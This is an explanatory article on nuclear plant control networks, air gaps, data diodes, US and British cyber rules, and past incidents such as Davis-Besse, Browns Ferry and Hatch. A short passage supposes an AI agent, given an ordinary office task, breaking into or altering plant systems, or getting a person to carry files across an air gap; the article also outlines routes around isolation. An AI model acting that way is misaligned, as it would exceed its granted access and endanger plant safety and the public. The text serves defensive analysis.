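# Could AI systems sabotage nuclear power plants through their networks? What past air-gap failures show

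## What runs a nuclear power plant, and what is an air gap?

A nuclear power plant uses the heat of a controlled nuclear chain reaction to make steam, which drives a turbine and an electric generator. In most designs, the coolant that carries heat away from the reactor core is water. Pumps move the coolant, valves direct it, and neutron-absorbing rods slow the chain reaction when inserted into the core. The computers, controllers and networks that monitor and run such equipment make up the plant's industrial control system. This system is a type of operational technology (OT), which NIST, the US standards institute, defines as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. Office information technology (IT), by contrast, handles email, records and purchasing.

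Sabotage through the network would mean disrupting or damaging the plant by feeding this equipment false data or wrong commands. The usual reassurance is that an "air gap" separates the control systems from the internet, but this needs re-examining now that AI models can write software and operate computers. How much protection an air gap offers depends on which of the plant's computers is involved, since they do not all share a network and only some of them can control physical equipment.

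### One temperature reading, from the pipe to the office

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) described the path of a plant measurement in a 2011 introductory guide. For coolant temperature, the sensor is usually a thermocouple, which turns heat into a very small voltage, or a resistance temperature detector, whose electrical resistance changes as it warms. The sensor touches the pipe or sits in a protective sleeve that extends into the flow. A transmitter converts the sensor's output into a standard current of between 4 and 20 milliamperes. If the transmitter covers 250 to 350 °C, then 4 milliamperes stands for 250 °C, 12 for 300 °C, and 20 for 350 °C. The scale starts at 4 so that a current of zero can only mean a break in the circuit.

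Up to this point there is no network. An analog cable carries one measurement in one direction, from the sensor through a sealed opening in the containment wall, the barrier that holds radioactivity in. Outside the wall, the signal can branch to several destinations.

One branch leads to a controller, which compares the reading with a set point, the target value, and acts on the difference, for example by opening a valve wider or speeding up a pump. An analog controller does this with currents and electronic circuits. A digital controller turns the current into a number, runs a program on it and converts the result back into a signal for the valve. A common digital type is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer that reads sensors and switches equipment according to a stored program. Digital controllers exchange data over the plant network, which links the computers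 that monitor and control the plant's equipment.

In the control room, the temperature reading may appear on a dial with its own wire or on a screen that gets its data from the plant network. The dial only displays the temperature. Many modern screens also let an operator move a valve by clicking on its symbol, because software translates the click into a command. These screens therefore both receive readings and send commands.

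The plant computer, which is normally on the plant network, also receives the reading, along with thousands of others. It stores them, draws trends and lists alarms. Where a signal comes from safety equipment, designers often put an isolating amplifier in front of the recording system so that a fault in the recorder cannot disturb the original signal. Finally, a gateway or firewall passes a copy of the data to the company's office network, where an engineer opens the temperature graph at a desk. The computers on this network handle email and purchasing, and they normally have an internet connection.

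This last step exists because people outside the plant want its data. *Cyber Security at Civil Nuclear Facilities* (Baylon, Brunt and Livingstone, 2015), a study for the London institute Chatham House, draws on 30 interviews. It found that head offices want to analyse a plant's performance as it runs, regulators want diagnostics quickly after a malfunction, and suppliers want to watch their own equipment for faults. One interviewee remembered doing all of this by telephone 25 or 30 years earlier.

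### What each kind of system can do

Four kinds of equipment handled that reading or could have done so, and the consequences of tampering differ a great deal between them.

Safety systems shut the reactor down, cool it or contain radioactivity when something goes wrong. Their best-known action is the reactor trip, a rapid shutdown of the chain reaction that an operator can also start by hand. Ordinary control systems keep power, pressure and water levels within their intended ranges during normal operation. Monitoring systems record and display plant data. Office computers hold documents, drawings and copies of plant data, and should not control equipment such as valves.

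Monitoring is mostly harmless, but operators act on what they see, so the IAEA ranks radiation monitoring and the display of information for emergency response above equipment with no bearing on safety. Its three grades, from highest to lowest, are safety, safety-related and not-safety. Reactor power control is safety-related, and the screens that keep debris out of the cooling-water intake are not-safety. American documents use "safety-related" for the top grade, so the term can refer to a reactor's trip system in an American document and to its everyday power control in an IAEA one.

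### Hardwired safety equipment and its digital replacements

Many older reactors trip without any software. Several channels measure the same quantity, and each has a device that switches when the reading crosses a limit. The switches feed relays, which are electromagnetic contacts, wired so that the reactor trips when any two of four channels pass the limit. Baylon and colleagues point out that to change what such a circuit does, an attacker would have to go to it and physically alter it. Many of these systems also predate networking, so no message can reach them.

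Plants use this equipment because they have been slow to replace it, not because anyone chose it to resist hackers. In 2011 the IAEA said that most plants' instrumentation and control systems still relied largely on process technology from the 1950s and 1960s, although computing had transformed other industries since then. The agency attributed the delay to regulatory concerns, costs that owners struggled to justify, piecemeal upgrading, staff without the right training, and organisational inertia. Safety systems change most slowly because their designers generally accept only mature, proven technology.

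Relay contacts corrode and collect dust, vibration can make relays malfunction, and a failed part in a large relay system may go unnoticed until it is needed. Spare parts also become unavailable. A plant may run for 40 to 60 years and has to replace its instrumentation several times in that span, now usually with digital equipment.

A digital replacement can test itself and measure more accurately, which sometimes lets a plant safely produce more power. But it also runs on code, which someone can change without touching a circuit. Even a sensor's "smart" transmitter may accept new settings and recalibration remotely, so a cable that once only carried readings from the sensor can now also carry instructions to it.

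However, a computerised trip system with no data link to anything else is still out of reach of a network attack, so much depends on what the designers connect to it. One of Baylon and colleagues' anonymous interviewees complained that microprocessors make it cheap to put control and safety functions in the same device, which leaves the plant with one less backup. That would run against the practice the IAEA describes, in which safety systems are separated from lower-grade equipment physically, electrically and in their communications, so that nothing in the lower-grade equipment can block a safety action. The interviewee named no plant, so the remark is better read as a warning that designers may be tempted to combine these functions than as evidence of how often they do.

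New reactors lack the protection that old equipment gives earlier plants. GE Vernova's preliminary safety report for the BWRX-300, a small reactor design, describes a digital control system integrated from the start. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) advises plants that are upgrading a safety system to digital equipment to build security into every phase of the work.

### Air gap, one-way gateway, firewall, segmentation

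An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and less trusted networks. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) quotes and answers a 2022 exchange about security rules for web certificates, which includes a stricter candidate definition. It requires that no electrical, wireless or other networking link exist and that data cross only with human intervention and a transfer device. A person can therefore still carry data across an air gap on removable media (USB sticks, disks and laptops moved between systems).

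People also use "air gap" for much weaker arrangements. TechTarget's *air gapping*, a trade-press explainer, includes "logical" air gaps, where encryption and access rights separate systems that share one network. Baylon and colleagues found that the nuclear industry also uses the term for plants with a connection that only lets data out. It therefore helps to ask which arrangement a plant operator means by an air gap.

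A simplified layout has four zones in a row: the internet, the office network, the plant network and the safety systems. The temperature reading has to travel outward, from the plant network to the office, while the danger comes from messages that travel inward. The table shows what crosses the boundary between office and plant under each arrangement.

| Barrier between office and plant network | Temperature reading going out | Message from the office to a controller | File on a USB stick |
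|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Only if someone carries it | No network path | Gets in if someone plugs it in |
| One-way gateway | Passes automatically | No network path | Gets in if someone plugs it in |
| Firewall | Passes if the rules allow | Passes if the rules allow, or if an intruder changes them | Gets in if someone plugs it in |
| No barrier | Passes | Passes | Gets in if someone plugs it in |

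A firewall is a device or program that passes or blocks traffic according to rules. Administrators can set it to allow only connections that start inside the plant, but Baylon and colleagues judged that a hacker could change this setting fairly easily. Data can also enter while the rule is in place, because most network connections need replies, and a firewall that lets a plant computer open a connection usually lets the replies back in. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) notes that practice on outbound traffic varies considerably, and recommends that organisations consider making the outbound rules as strict as the inbound ones.

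A one-way gateway, or data diode, achieves the same effect with hardware. A laser on the plant side sends data down an optical fibre to a receiver on the office side, and the receiver cannot send anything back. Baylon and colleagues call this nearly impossible to breach, except perhaps by a highly advanced state, but their assessment applies only to the fibre link. In a 2022 draft guide, the NRC warned that a data diode alone does not give adequate protection, because an attacker can go around it through suppliers, portable media, wireless links or physical presence at the site. An air gap has the same weakness, as the last column of the table shows.

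Segmentation divides a network into zones and controls the traffic between them, which determines how far a message can travel once it is inside. NIST describes a common scheme in which each zone can exchange traffic only with neighbouring zones, so a computer on the business network can never send messages directly to a pump controller. There is often a buffer zone between the office and plant networks, with a server that holds a copy of the temperature readings. The engineer's computer gets the readings from that server instead of from the plant. Firewalls or one-way gateways enforce the divisions, but they do little to stop an intruder from moving around within a zone. If the whole plant network is one large zone, strong defences at its edge do not restrict movement inside it.

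The NRC's draft gives an example of an acceptable design with five nested levels. Systems for safety and security functions sit at the innermost, Level 4, and data may flow only outward from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2. (The final guide followed on 3 February 2023, according to Gavrilas, in *Response to SRM-CTH210414-NSIR, Issuance of Regulatory Guide 5.71, Revision 1*.) NIST's guide uses the opposite numbering, with sensors and valves at Level 0 and the business network at Level 4, so a correct statement about "Level 4" can sound alarming to a reader who has the other scheme in mind. Zones can also be graded by the importance of what they do in new designs. Sandia National Laboratories' *Design of Defensive Cybersecurity Architectures for Sodium Fast Reactors* (2026) applies this approach to reactors that use liquid sodium as coolant, and suggests that the work can begin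 as early as the design of individual systems.

### What "the plant is connected to the internet" can mean

The sentence can make any of three claims, and evidence for one of them is often offered as if it proved another.

The weakest form of connection is that the company's office is online, as it is at almost any business. An intruder there can steal drawings, personnel records and correspondence. Some of this could help them plan something worse, but access to the office network alone doesn't let them operate a pump.

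A stronger claim is that a two-way path connects the office network to the plant network, such as a firewall with permissive rules or a supplier's remote-access link. An intruder who found this path could try to reach the controllers and screens that run the plant from day to day. A gateway that only sends data out of the plant network connects the plant in a sense, but it is not a two-way path.

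The strongest claim, that an outsider can reach a safety system, needs separate evidence, because a plant may allow traffic into its ordinary control systems and still isolate the protection system that shuts down the reactor in an emergency. More than a decade ago, an anonymous interviewee told Baylon and colleagues that some countries let suppliers connect remotely to digital reactor protection systems. An intruder using such a connection might cause a needless shutdown or, far more seriously, block a necessary one. Even where these connections exist, access to one system would not be enough to release radioactivity, since other independent protections would also have to fail.

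Another interviewee described using a search engine for internet-connected industrial equipment to find which of one European country's nuclear plants were online. Equipment found this way is internet-exposed, meaning anyone can reach it directly from the public internet without first going through an office network. But matching a device's location to a plant on a map does not show what the device controls, which could be something like the ventilation in a visitor centre.

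### What "AI could exploit this" can mean

This phrase has two readings. In the first, people attack the plant and use AI as a tool. A person picks the target, and a model drafts deceptive emails, explains unfamiliar control equipment or writes the code. The person may hand most of the work to an AI agent, a model that uses tools and takes many steps toward a goal with little human help, but the intent is still human.

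On the other reading, someone gives an AI agent an ordinary task, and the agent breaks into systems or alters them while pursuing it. Nobody asked for an attack, so the explanation has to come from how the agent behaves and what access it has.

A one-way gateway has no inward path for a message, whether a person or a program sends it. To get a file in on removable media, a human attacker can bribe an employee or tamper with a delivery, while an AI agent would have to get a person to carry it in, knowingly or not. An outside attacker usually starts on the internet and must first enter the office network. An agent that the company has installed for office work is already on that network with a valid account, so its first barrier is the boundary with the plant network. If the company has also given it maintenance access to plant equipment, it starts past that boundary too.

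## How connected are nuclear plants to outside networks?

Plant owners rarely publish which of these barriers they use, so outsiders have to rely on interviews, regulations and the occasional court case. For the Chatham House study that the previous section drew on, Baylon and colleagues interviewed people who work in the field.

### The Chatham House interviews

The project ran for 18 months in 2014 and 2015. Besides the 30 interviews, Baylon and colleagues used published literature, three expert workshops and comments from specialists at international conferences. The interviewees came from countries including the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Ukraine and Russia, and from international bodies such as the IAEA. One had managed two US plants, others handled cyber security for companies that own Canadian and French plants, and another worked for a Japanese equipment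 supplier. The study cites all the interviewees by number because several wanted to stay anonymous.

In a Chatham House summary published on 5 October 2015, Baylon and colleagues called it a myth that all nuclear facilities are cut off from the public internet. Some sites had virtual private network (VPN) links, encrypted tunnels that let a distant computer join a private network over the internet. The people running the sites sometimes did not know about these links.

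The interviews suggest how a company can lose track of its network connections. A contractor sets up a wireless network in an office for convenience and doesn't tell the administrators. A maintenance worker adds a router for one job and forgets to remove it. Or someone replaces a worn part with one that has the same serial number, but the manufacturer has since added Wi-Fi to it. According to Baylon and colleagues, network diagrams of nuclear facilities are therefore often wrong.

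Other links had an ordinary business purpose, such as the remote monitoring by suppliers described earlier. One interviewee said that every plant has several suppliers, and another said that many of them also want remote access to install updates. The search engines mentioned earlier can find some of the connected components.

One connected plant is enough to disprove the claim that all plants are air-gapped, but showing how many are connected requires different evidence. Baylon and colleagues interviewed people chosen for their expertise, not a random sample of plants, and their methods did not include audits of the sites described. An interviewee who has seen one forgotten router may give much the same answer as one who has seen fifty, so readers cannot convert the phrase "a number of nuclear facilities" into a percentage.

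The study may overstate the problem, because security specialists may spend more of their time at sites that have problems. It could also understate the problem, since it found that nuclear facilities seldom disclose incidents, so even insiders may hear of only a few. The evidence is old. One of the study's examples of an infection entering a plant through a VPN is the 2003 incident at Davis-Besse in Ohio, six years before the current US cyber security rule.

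One interviewee said that many operators deny having any internet connection and conclude that they face no risk. Several others maintained that a cyber attack could not release radiation. In the US trade press, FCW's *Do air gaps protect nuke power plant systems?* described nuclear control systems as "typically isolated from the Internet" but accepted that hackers might find ways across the gap. Most plants could be isolated while a number of others are not.

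Two people from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also attended project meetings and gave advice, but according to the study's acknowledgments, readers should not treat its conclusions as the ONR's formal position. Brunt, a co-author, had earlier been the British government's regulator for civil nuclear security.

### What the rules demand

US law requires plants to protect their computers but leaves the method largely open. The main rule, 10 CFR 73.54 (eCFR, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*), dates from 2009 and does not contain the words "air gap" or "one-way". It requires a reactor's owner to provide "high assurance" of adequate protection against cyber attacks up to the "design basis threat", the level of attack that a plant's defences must be able to handle. The rule covers systems for safety, security and emergency preparedness, along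 with support equipment whose compromise would harm any of those functions. The owner must build layered defences, be able to detect, respond to and recover from attacks, and submit a cyber security plan to the NRC for approval.

"High assurance" also sounds stricter than it is. The Commission treats the phrase as equivalent to "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", according to a footnote in NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), the draft guide with the five nested levels.

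The isolation requirements, including the outward-only flow from the two innermost levels, come from Regulatory Guide 5.71, which the NRC first issued in January 2010. The guide is not binding, and an owner can propose another method if it can justify it. The NRC also accepts a template written by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. However, the rule requires owners to carry out their approved plans, so any isolation that a plan describes becomes binding for that plant.

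The industry and the NRC have disagreed about how much equipment the rule should cover. In October 2010 the NRC decided to include the parts of the "balance of plant" (equipment outside the reactor system, such as the turbine and generator) that relate to radiological safety. The NEI petitioned for a narrower scope in June 2014, and the NRC (2021) denied the petition seven years later.

A US plant with one-way gateways differs from what the study describes. Suppose a supplier wants to monitor a pump and occasionally update the software in its controller. At a plant that allows remote access, the supplier can do both through a VPN, and anyone who steals the supplier's login may be able to use the same connection. At a plant with a one-way gateway around its inner levels, the supplier can still see the pump's readings, because the gateway sends a copy to the office side. But a VPN needs messages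 to travel in both directions, so it can't reach the controller, and someone has to carry the update in on a laptop or USB stick.

The laptop remains a way in, and the NRC has insisted that owners protect it. In 2012 the agency accepted the NEI's guidance on which systems the rule covers, with two exceptions. One was for wording that owners might have read as excluding digital test and maintenance equipment for safety systems, which the NRC said the rule covers.

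The study's findings therefore may not apply to American plants, and plants elsewhere may not use the American arrangement. One interviewee told Baylon and colleagues that countries differ in their use of data diodes because regulations leave room for interpretation. Even in the United States, the gateway protects only the equipment that an owner has placed behind it.

The IAEA gives advice, and national regulators decide what to enforce. That advice includes separating safety systems from lower-grade equipment, as described earlier. Baylon and colleagues noted that many countries follow IAEA guidance, but they also found too few regulatory standards for cyber security and urged countries without an effective approach to adopt one.

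Britain, like the United States, relies on security plans for individual sites. Under the Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003, the regulator approves each site's plan, and an operator that fails to follow it commits an offence. An operator can therefore break the law by skipping a check promised in the plan, even if no intruder takes advantage.

### What inspectors and a court have found

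The NRC (2026) stated in June that all operating US nuclear power plants have fully implemented their cyber security plans. It said this to explain why it could delete an outdated paragraph from the rule, not to report inspection results. Still, the regulator's account of the fleet describes a more controlled situation than the interviews of 2014 and 2015 did.

According to the same document, no plant has ever filed a notice under a 2015 rule that requires plants to notify the NRC of certain cyber security events. The NRC explains that owners have instead used the older reporting channels for safety and security events, so the lack of notices under this rule doesn't show that there were no cyber incidents.

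The NRC cited issues from its cyber security inspections as one reason for revising the guide. Outsiders cannot easily check the details, because owners keep their procedures and site-specific analyses available for inspectors but do not have to submit them with the plan. The NRC also withholds the detailed cyber requirements it imposed by order in 2002 and 2003, after the September 11 attacks.

A British prosecution provides more detail. Sellafield, in north-west England, is a large complex that stores and treats nuclear waste, holds plutonium and dismantles old facilities. The state-owned company that runs it, Sellafield Ltd, pleaded guilty in June 2024 to three offences. According to ONR's *Sellafield Ltd fined £332,500 for cyber security shortfalls* (2024), the company had failed to follow its approved plan in these respects:

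- By March 2023, it had not adequately protected sensitive nuclear information on its IT network.
- By March 2021, it had not arranged annual checks of its operational technology by an authorised tester.
- By March 2022, it had not arranged the equivalent checks of its IT systems.

In October 2024 the court fined the company £332,500 and ordered it to pay £53,253.20 in prosecution costs. The judge placed the company's culpability at the high end of medium. The Record reported that the company had assured the regulator it was carrying out the annual checks when it was not. It also reported that the judge attributed the shortcomings to the sector's difficulty recruiting qualified staff. NucNet reported a finding that 75% of the company's servers were vulnerable to attack.

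The ONR found no evidence that anyone had exploited these weaknesses. *The Guardian* had reported that hackers linked to Russia and China had compromised the site, but Sellafield and the British government denied this, according to The Record. The company's lawyers told the court that no cyber attack on the site had ever succeeded, Computer Weekly reported. Without the annual checks, however, the company had less evidence for this claim than it should have had.

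None of the three charges alleged that Sellafield had connected its control systems to the internet. The charge about missed technical checks on operational technology is the most relevant to isolation, because such checks can find a forgotten router or an undocumented VPN. A site that skips them has less reason to trust its network diagram, but the missed checks do not show that Sellafield's barriers had failed.

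An attack could also have caused harm without physical sabotage. In 2023 an ONR inspector noted that recovery from ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, could take up to 18 months and could affect work to reduce the site's most serious hazards. The ONR reported improvements under new leadership by the time of sentencing. Computer Weekly described the case as the regulator's first prosecution under the 2003 regulations, so it does not show how common such failings are at other British sites.

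### Upgrades, remote operation and the US rules in 2026

Digital upgrades make older plants easier to connect. Many plants built between the 1960s and 1980s had heavily customised control systems, so an attacker needed specific knowledge of each one. Baylon and colleagues reported that since the 1990s owners have increasingly combined these systems with networks built on commercial software such as Windows and Linux, which hackers already know how to exploit from other industries. An upgraded controller may still have no outside connection, but it is easier to connect later, and the supplier may have a commercial reason to request a connection.

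Some of these requests require much less access than others. A one-way gateway is enough for a supplier that only monitors for faults, but remote maintenance requires an inbound connection. So does remote operation, in which someone at another location sends commands to the reactor.

US licensing rules now allow remote operation of advanced reactors. In March 2026 the NRC finalised Part 53, a new framework for these reactors, as Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reported. PolicyRisk's summary, *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*, lists reduced staffing and remote operation among the approaches the rule allows. A company that wants to use this option still has to design a suitable reactor, obtain a licence and build the plant.

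A remotely operated reactor could not rely on a one-way gateway for its command link, because commands have to reach the plant from outside. Its designers could still keep the protection system separate, with local sensors that trigger a shutdown regardless of what arrives over the link. An intruder on the link might then be able to interrupt power production but not block a shutdown. The danger added by the remote connection would depend on whether the protection system stays separate.

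Part 53 has its own cyber security rule, 10 CFR 73.110, which bases the level of protection on the consequences an attack could have. The NRC says this approach allows for the different levels of risk among reactor technologies. For example, a small reactor that can cool itself without powered pumps might need less protection for its pump controls than a large reactor that depends on its pumps. The approach is reasonable if the designers have identified the consequences correctly, but if they overlook a way an attack could cause harm, the computers involved could have too little protection.

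AI tools in plants should also be judged by the access they get. A model that runs in an outside data centre needs a two-way internet link to receive questions and return answers. If staff use it on the office network to search manuals, it need not create any path to the plant's controllers. A model that looks for early signs of pump failure could use the copy of the readings on the office side of a one-way gateway. But a model allowed to adjust the pump must be able to send commands to the control system. If it runs outside the plant, it needs the kind of inward connection that the gateway is meant to prevent.

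The NRC is also revising its general security rules. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, directed the agency to reduce "unnecessary burdens" in its reactor security requirements and respond to "credible risks". The agency published its proposal in June 2026. The main changes that bear on computers and networks are these:

| Subject | Existing arrangement | Proposed change |
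|---|---|---|
| Security controls in Regulatory Guide 5.71 | The 2023 revision applies | Cut about 19% of the controls and give owners credit for other good practices already in use |
| New applicants under the older licensing routes, Parts 50 and 52 | They follow 10 CFR 73.54 | They choose between that rule and the consequence-based rule |
| Cyber event notices | A separate rule sets out what plants must report | Plants report through the general safety and security channels |
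| Sensitive plant security documents, called "safeguards information" | Staff store and process them only on standalone computers | Staff may view them over a network, with specified security controls |

The reactor cyber security rule never mentions an air gap, but the NRC does require documents about a plant's defences to be stored on computers without network connections. It now wants to relax that requirement because standalone computers are a significant burden, particularly for companies designing new reactors, and because cyber security has matured since the NRC last changed the rules. An intruder who obtained these documents could learn about a plant's defences without touching any of its equipment.

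The smaller set of controls could weaken isolation, depending on which ones the NRC removes. The agency says the cuts are meant to prioritize safety and security over general "cybersecurity hygiene". They could reduce paperwork for equipment that poses little danger, but they could also remove routine precautions that would have caught an intruder before they reached anything important. The proposal keeps the central duty to protect safety, security and emergency systems.

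The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended the wider package, arguing that the existing rules reflect the threats and technologies of the past. The agency estimates net savings of between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all of it going to the industry. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the package would let owners dramatically weaken their protection against terrorist attacks. That criticism concerns plant security as a whole, so it is not direct evidence about the cyber controls.

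Public comments on the security proposal closed on 27 July 2026. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported on 28 October that the NRC had finalised its first major change to reactor regulations under the order. That change covered the reuse of government test data in licence applications, so the security proposal was still pending. The NRC intends to give plants 180 days to comply after it publishes a final version, and until then owners must keep following the existing rules and their approved plans.

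## What happened when malware or network faults reached nuclear sites?

The table lists eight cases in which malware or faulty network traffic reached a nuclear site, each confirmed by a regulator, an operator or a government. Official accounts describe how far the malware or traffic got and what happened to the reactor. The list starts with the cases that went deepest into the plant's equipment. The last four never got beyond office systems, although people often cite them as attacks on reactors.

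| Year | Site | Malicious or accidental | Route | Deepest system reached | Effect on the reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Browns Ferry 3, Alabama | Accidental, as far as the NRC could tell | Excess traffic inside the plant network, source unknown | Controllers of both recirculation pumps | Operators shut it down by hand |
| 2008 | Hatch 2, Georgia | Accidental | Software update on an office-side computer with a two-way link to the plant | A main control system | Automatic trip from full power |
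| 2003 | Davis-Besse, Ohio | Malicious, but not aimed at the plant | Contractor's line that bypassed the office firewall | Safety display and plant computer (monitoring only) | None: already shut down, with no fuel inside |
| 2016 | Gundremmingen B, Germany | Malicious, apparently not aimed at the plant | Probably a USB stick | Data and display system for the fuel-loading machine | None: already shut down for maintenance |
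| 2014 | Monju, Japan | Malicious | Update to a video player | **Office side only:** a paperwork computer in the control room | None: not operating |
| 2014 | Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power, South Korea | Malicious and targeted | Emails carrying malware | **Office side only** | None |
| 2017 | Wolf Creek, Kansas | Malicious and targeted | Deceptive emails | **Office side only** | None |
| 2019 | Kudankulam, India | Malicious | Not published | **Office side only** | None |

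### Davis-Besse: a worm on a contractor's line

Davis-Besse, in Ohio, is the clearest case of malware entering a nuclear plant through connected networks. The malware was a worm called Slammer, which spread around the world on 25 January 2003. A worm copies itself from one computer to another without anyone opening a file or clicking a link.

The Slammer worm exploited a flaw in SQL Server 2000, a Microsoft database program. Each infected server sent copies to random internet addresses, and any vulnerable server that received one started doing the same. The traffic slowed email and web browsing worldwide. According to CBS News' *Nuke Plants Get Internet Warning*, it also briefly stopped many Bank of America customers from withdrawing cash, and nobody traced the worm's origin.

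The plant's operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear, had a firewall between its office network and the outside world, and this firewall blocked the type of traffic that Slammer used. The worm got around it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Information Notice 2003-14* (2003) describes the route:

1. Slammer infected a server at the company of a consultant who supplied software to FirstEnergy.
2. The consultant had a T1 line, a leased data line, to FirstEnergy's corporate site. It joined the office network behind the firewall, so the worm's traffic never passed through the firewall's checks.
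3. Once on the office network, the worm infected other vulnerable servers.
4. The office network was linked to the plant network, and the worm crossed over. FirstEnergy put a firewall between the two only after the incident.

Computers at the site slowed down during the morning. By 4:50 p.m. the operators had lost the safety parameter display system, a computerised panel that shows the most important readings on the reactor's condition. It was out for 4 hours 50 minutes. By 5:13 p.m. they had also lost the plant process computer, which was out for 6 hours 9 minutes.

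The NRC did not report that the worm changed any readings or sent any commands. The volume of its traffic stopped the computers from communicating with each other. Slammer existed only in a server's working memory, so staff removed it by shutting the server down. They then disconnected the server from the network, installed Microsoft's patch and reconnected it.

FirstEnergy had missed two chances to prevent the infection. Microsoft had released the patch on 10 July 2002, more than six months before the infection, but the plant's computer engineers didn't know about it. In February 2002, the NRC had also issued a security order that alerted plant owners to outside connections that bypass their network protection. FirstEnergy's IT staff dealt with the order but did not tell the plant's computer engineers what they had done. Those engineers were responsible for the T1 line (Poulsen, 2003, *US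 warns nuke plants of worm threat*).

Some later accounts describe a different route. *Unheeded cybersecurity threat leaves nuclear power stations open to attack*, an article in The Conversation about the Chatham House study, describes an engineer whose infected home computer passed the worm to the plant over a VPN. The study also gives a VPN as the route.

The regulator's notice places the infection on a server at the consultant's company and the connection at FirstEnergy's corporate site, and it mentions neither a home computer nor a VPN. FirstEnergy's investigation found that a contractor had set up an unprotected connection to the corporate network, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's press release *NRC Issues Information Notice on Potential of Nuclear Power Plant Network* (2003). The home-connection story is therefore almost certainly wrong. This matters because a ban on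 connecting from home would have left the T1 line in place.

The harm was limited partly by luck, because the reactor had no fuel in it when the worm arrived. FirstEnergy had shut it down in February 2002 after workers found a hole in the steel cap of the reactor vessel. The NRC's chairman, Nils Diaz, said the plant was "in a safely defueled condition" at the time.

The plant's design also helped. Poulsen reported that the worm did not affect the safety display's analog backup. NRC rules required plants to isolate their safety systems from other systems or allow them only to send data out. The plant's control and protection functions kept working.

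The NRC acknowledged that the losses had burdened the operators, but it judged the event not significant and said that neither failed system affects a plant's safe operation. Markey (2003), a congressman from Massachusetts, challenged this in a letter to Diaz. He pointed out that plants had introduced the safety display after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and that it sends readings to the NRC's operations centre. He asked what would have happened at a running plant, since future worms "will not be polite enough to attack only defueled plants".

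The NRC was right that losing the display does not cause an accident or block a reactor trip. But an NRC spokesman told CBS News that operators use the two systems to monitor pressure and temperature during accidents. If the worm had struck during an accident, they would have had fewer ways to see what was happening.

### Browns Ferry: too much traffic on a separate network

On 19 August 2006, a network problem led to the shutdown of a running reactor at Browns Ferry in Alabama. Both recirculation pumps stopped at Unit 3, a boiling-water reactor. These pumps drive water through the core, where it boils. When they stop, the flow is too low for the reactor's power level, and conditions in the core can become unstable. The plant's procedures therefore require operators to shut the reactor down by hand, which they did.

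The pumps failed because the digital controllers for their motors stopped responding, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Information Notice 2007-15* (2007). These controllers shared a plant network with the programmable logic controller (PLC) for the condensate demineralizer, a device that The Register (2007) compared to a water softener. The PLC failed at the same time as the pump controllers.

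The network used Ethernet, the technology that commonly links office computers. On a basic Ethernet network, some messages go to every device, and each device has to spend time reading them even if they are meant for another. A controller that receives too many messages can respond late or lock up. Tests at the plant confirmed that excess traffic could make the pump controllers fail.

Nobody established where the traffic came from. The Register reported that the PLC appeared to have flooded the network. The NRC did not rule out that the traffic started elsewhere and disabled both the PLC and the pump controllers, and information from the PLC's supplier supported this explanation.

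Two members of Congress asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about a possible cyber attack. The NRC (2007) replied that it was confident there had been none, because the control network was physically and electrically independent of any network with outside connections. It added that nobody could reach the controllers remotely and that a review of plant data had found no evidence of outside influence. A spokesman for the Tennessee Valley Authority, which runs the plant, also told The Register that the network had no connection to the outside network.

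The NRC ruled out an attack without knowing what had caused the traffic. The network's isolation is good evidence against an intruder on the internet. It is weaker evidence against an infected laptop that someone plugged in on site, although the NRC found no sign of that either.

The operators shut the reactor down from 40% power, and all its safety systems performed as designed. *The Conversation* wrote that they had to do so "to avoid a meltdown", but the NRC did not go that far. It wrote that the event had put the plant in a potentially unstable condition and had "unnecessarily challenged" its safety systems.

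The failure could spread because a water-treatment controller and two pump controllers shared a network with too little to limit the traffic between them. An air gap would not have prevented this, because the network was already separate from the outside world. Before restarting Unit 3, the company disconnected that unit's pump controllers from the network, and it did the same at Unit 2. It later installed firewalls that limit the traffic reaching the pump and water-treatment controllers.

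Browns Ferry shows that an intruder could stop a pump without detailed knowledge of the pump or its control program, but they would first have to get onto the right network. In July 2007 the NRC told Congress that all US plants had finished assessing their own cyber security two months earlier. Its staff had not yet reviewed the assessments to find out which plants used remotely accessible controllers.

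### Hatch: an office update and a real loss of water

On 7 March 2008, an engineer from Southern Company, which managed the technology at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia, updated the software on a business-network computer. The computer monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's main control systems, and the update was meant to synchronise the data on the two systems. Krebs (2008) reported in *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* that when the computer restarted, it also reset the data on the control system. Unit 2 tripped automatically and stayed offline for 48 hours.

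The plant's same-day report to the regulator, reproduced in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008), describes a real fall in the water level. Krebs instead wrote that the safety systems had misread the missing data as a drop in the cooling water, which makes the trip sound like a false alarm.

Unit 2 was running at full power when it lost its feedwater, the supply that replaces the water leaving the reactor as steam. The reactor tripped when the water level had dropped to 3 inches above the instrument's zero mark, and all the control rods went in. At 35 inches below zero, two backup systems began pumping water in. The level fell to about 60 inches below zero, which still left around 90 inches (2.3 metres) of water above the top of the fuel. The backup systems then restored the level, though one delivered an unsteady flow until the operators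 took manual control of it.

The plant filed this report while still investigating the cause, so the report does not mention the software update. The two accounts are compatible if the reset disrupted the ordinary feedwater controls and the safety systems then reacted to a real loss of water. This explanation is an inference, but the readings in the plant's report are better evidence of the water level than a newspaper's paraphrase.

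A Southern Company spokeswoman told Krebs that technicians had already found two-way communication between certain office and control computers while looking for cyber vulnerabilities, but had not yet corrected it. The engineer who installed the update did not know that it would synchronise data in both directions. Afterwards, plant engineers physically removed the network connections between the affected servers.

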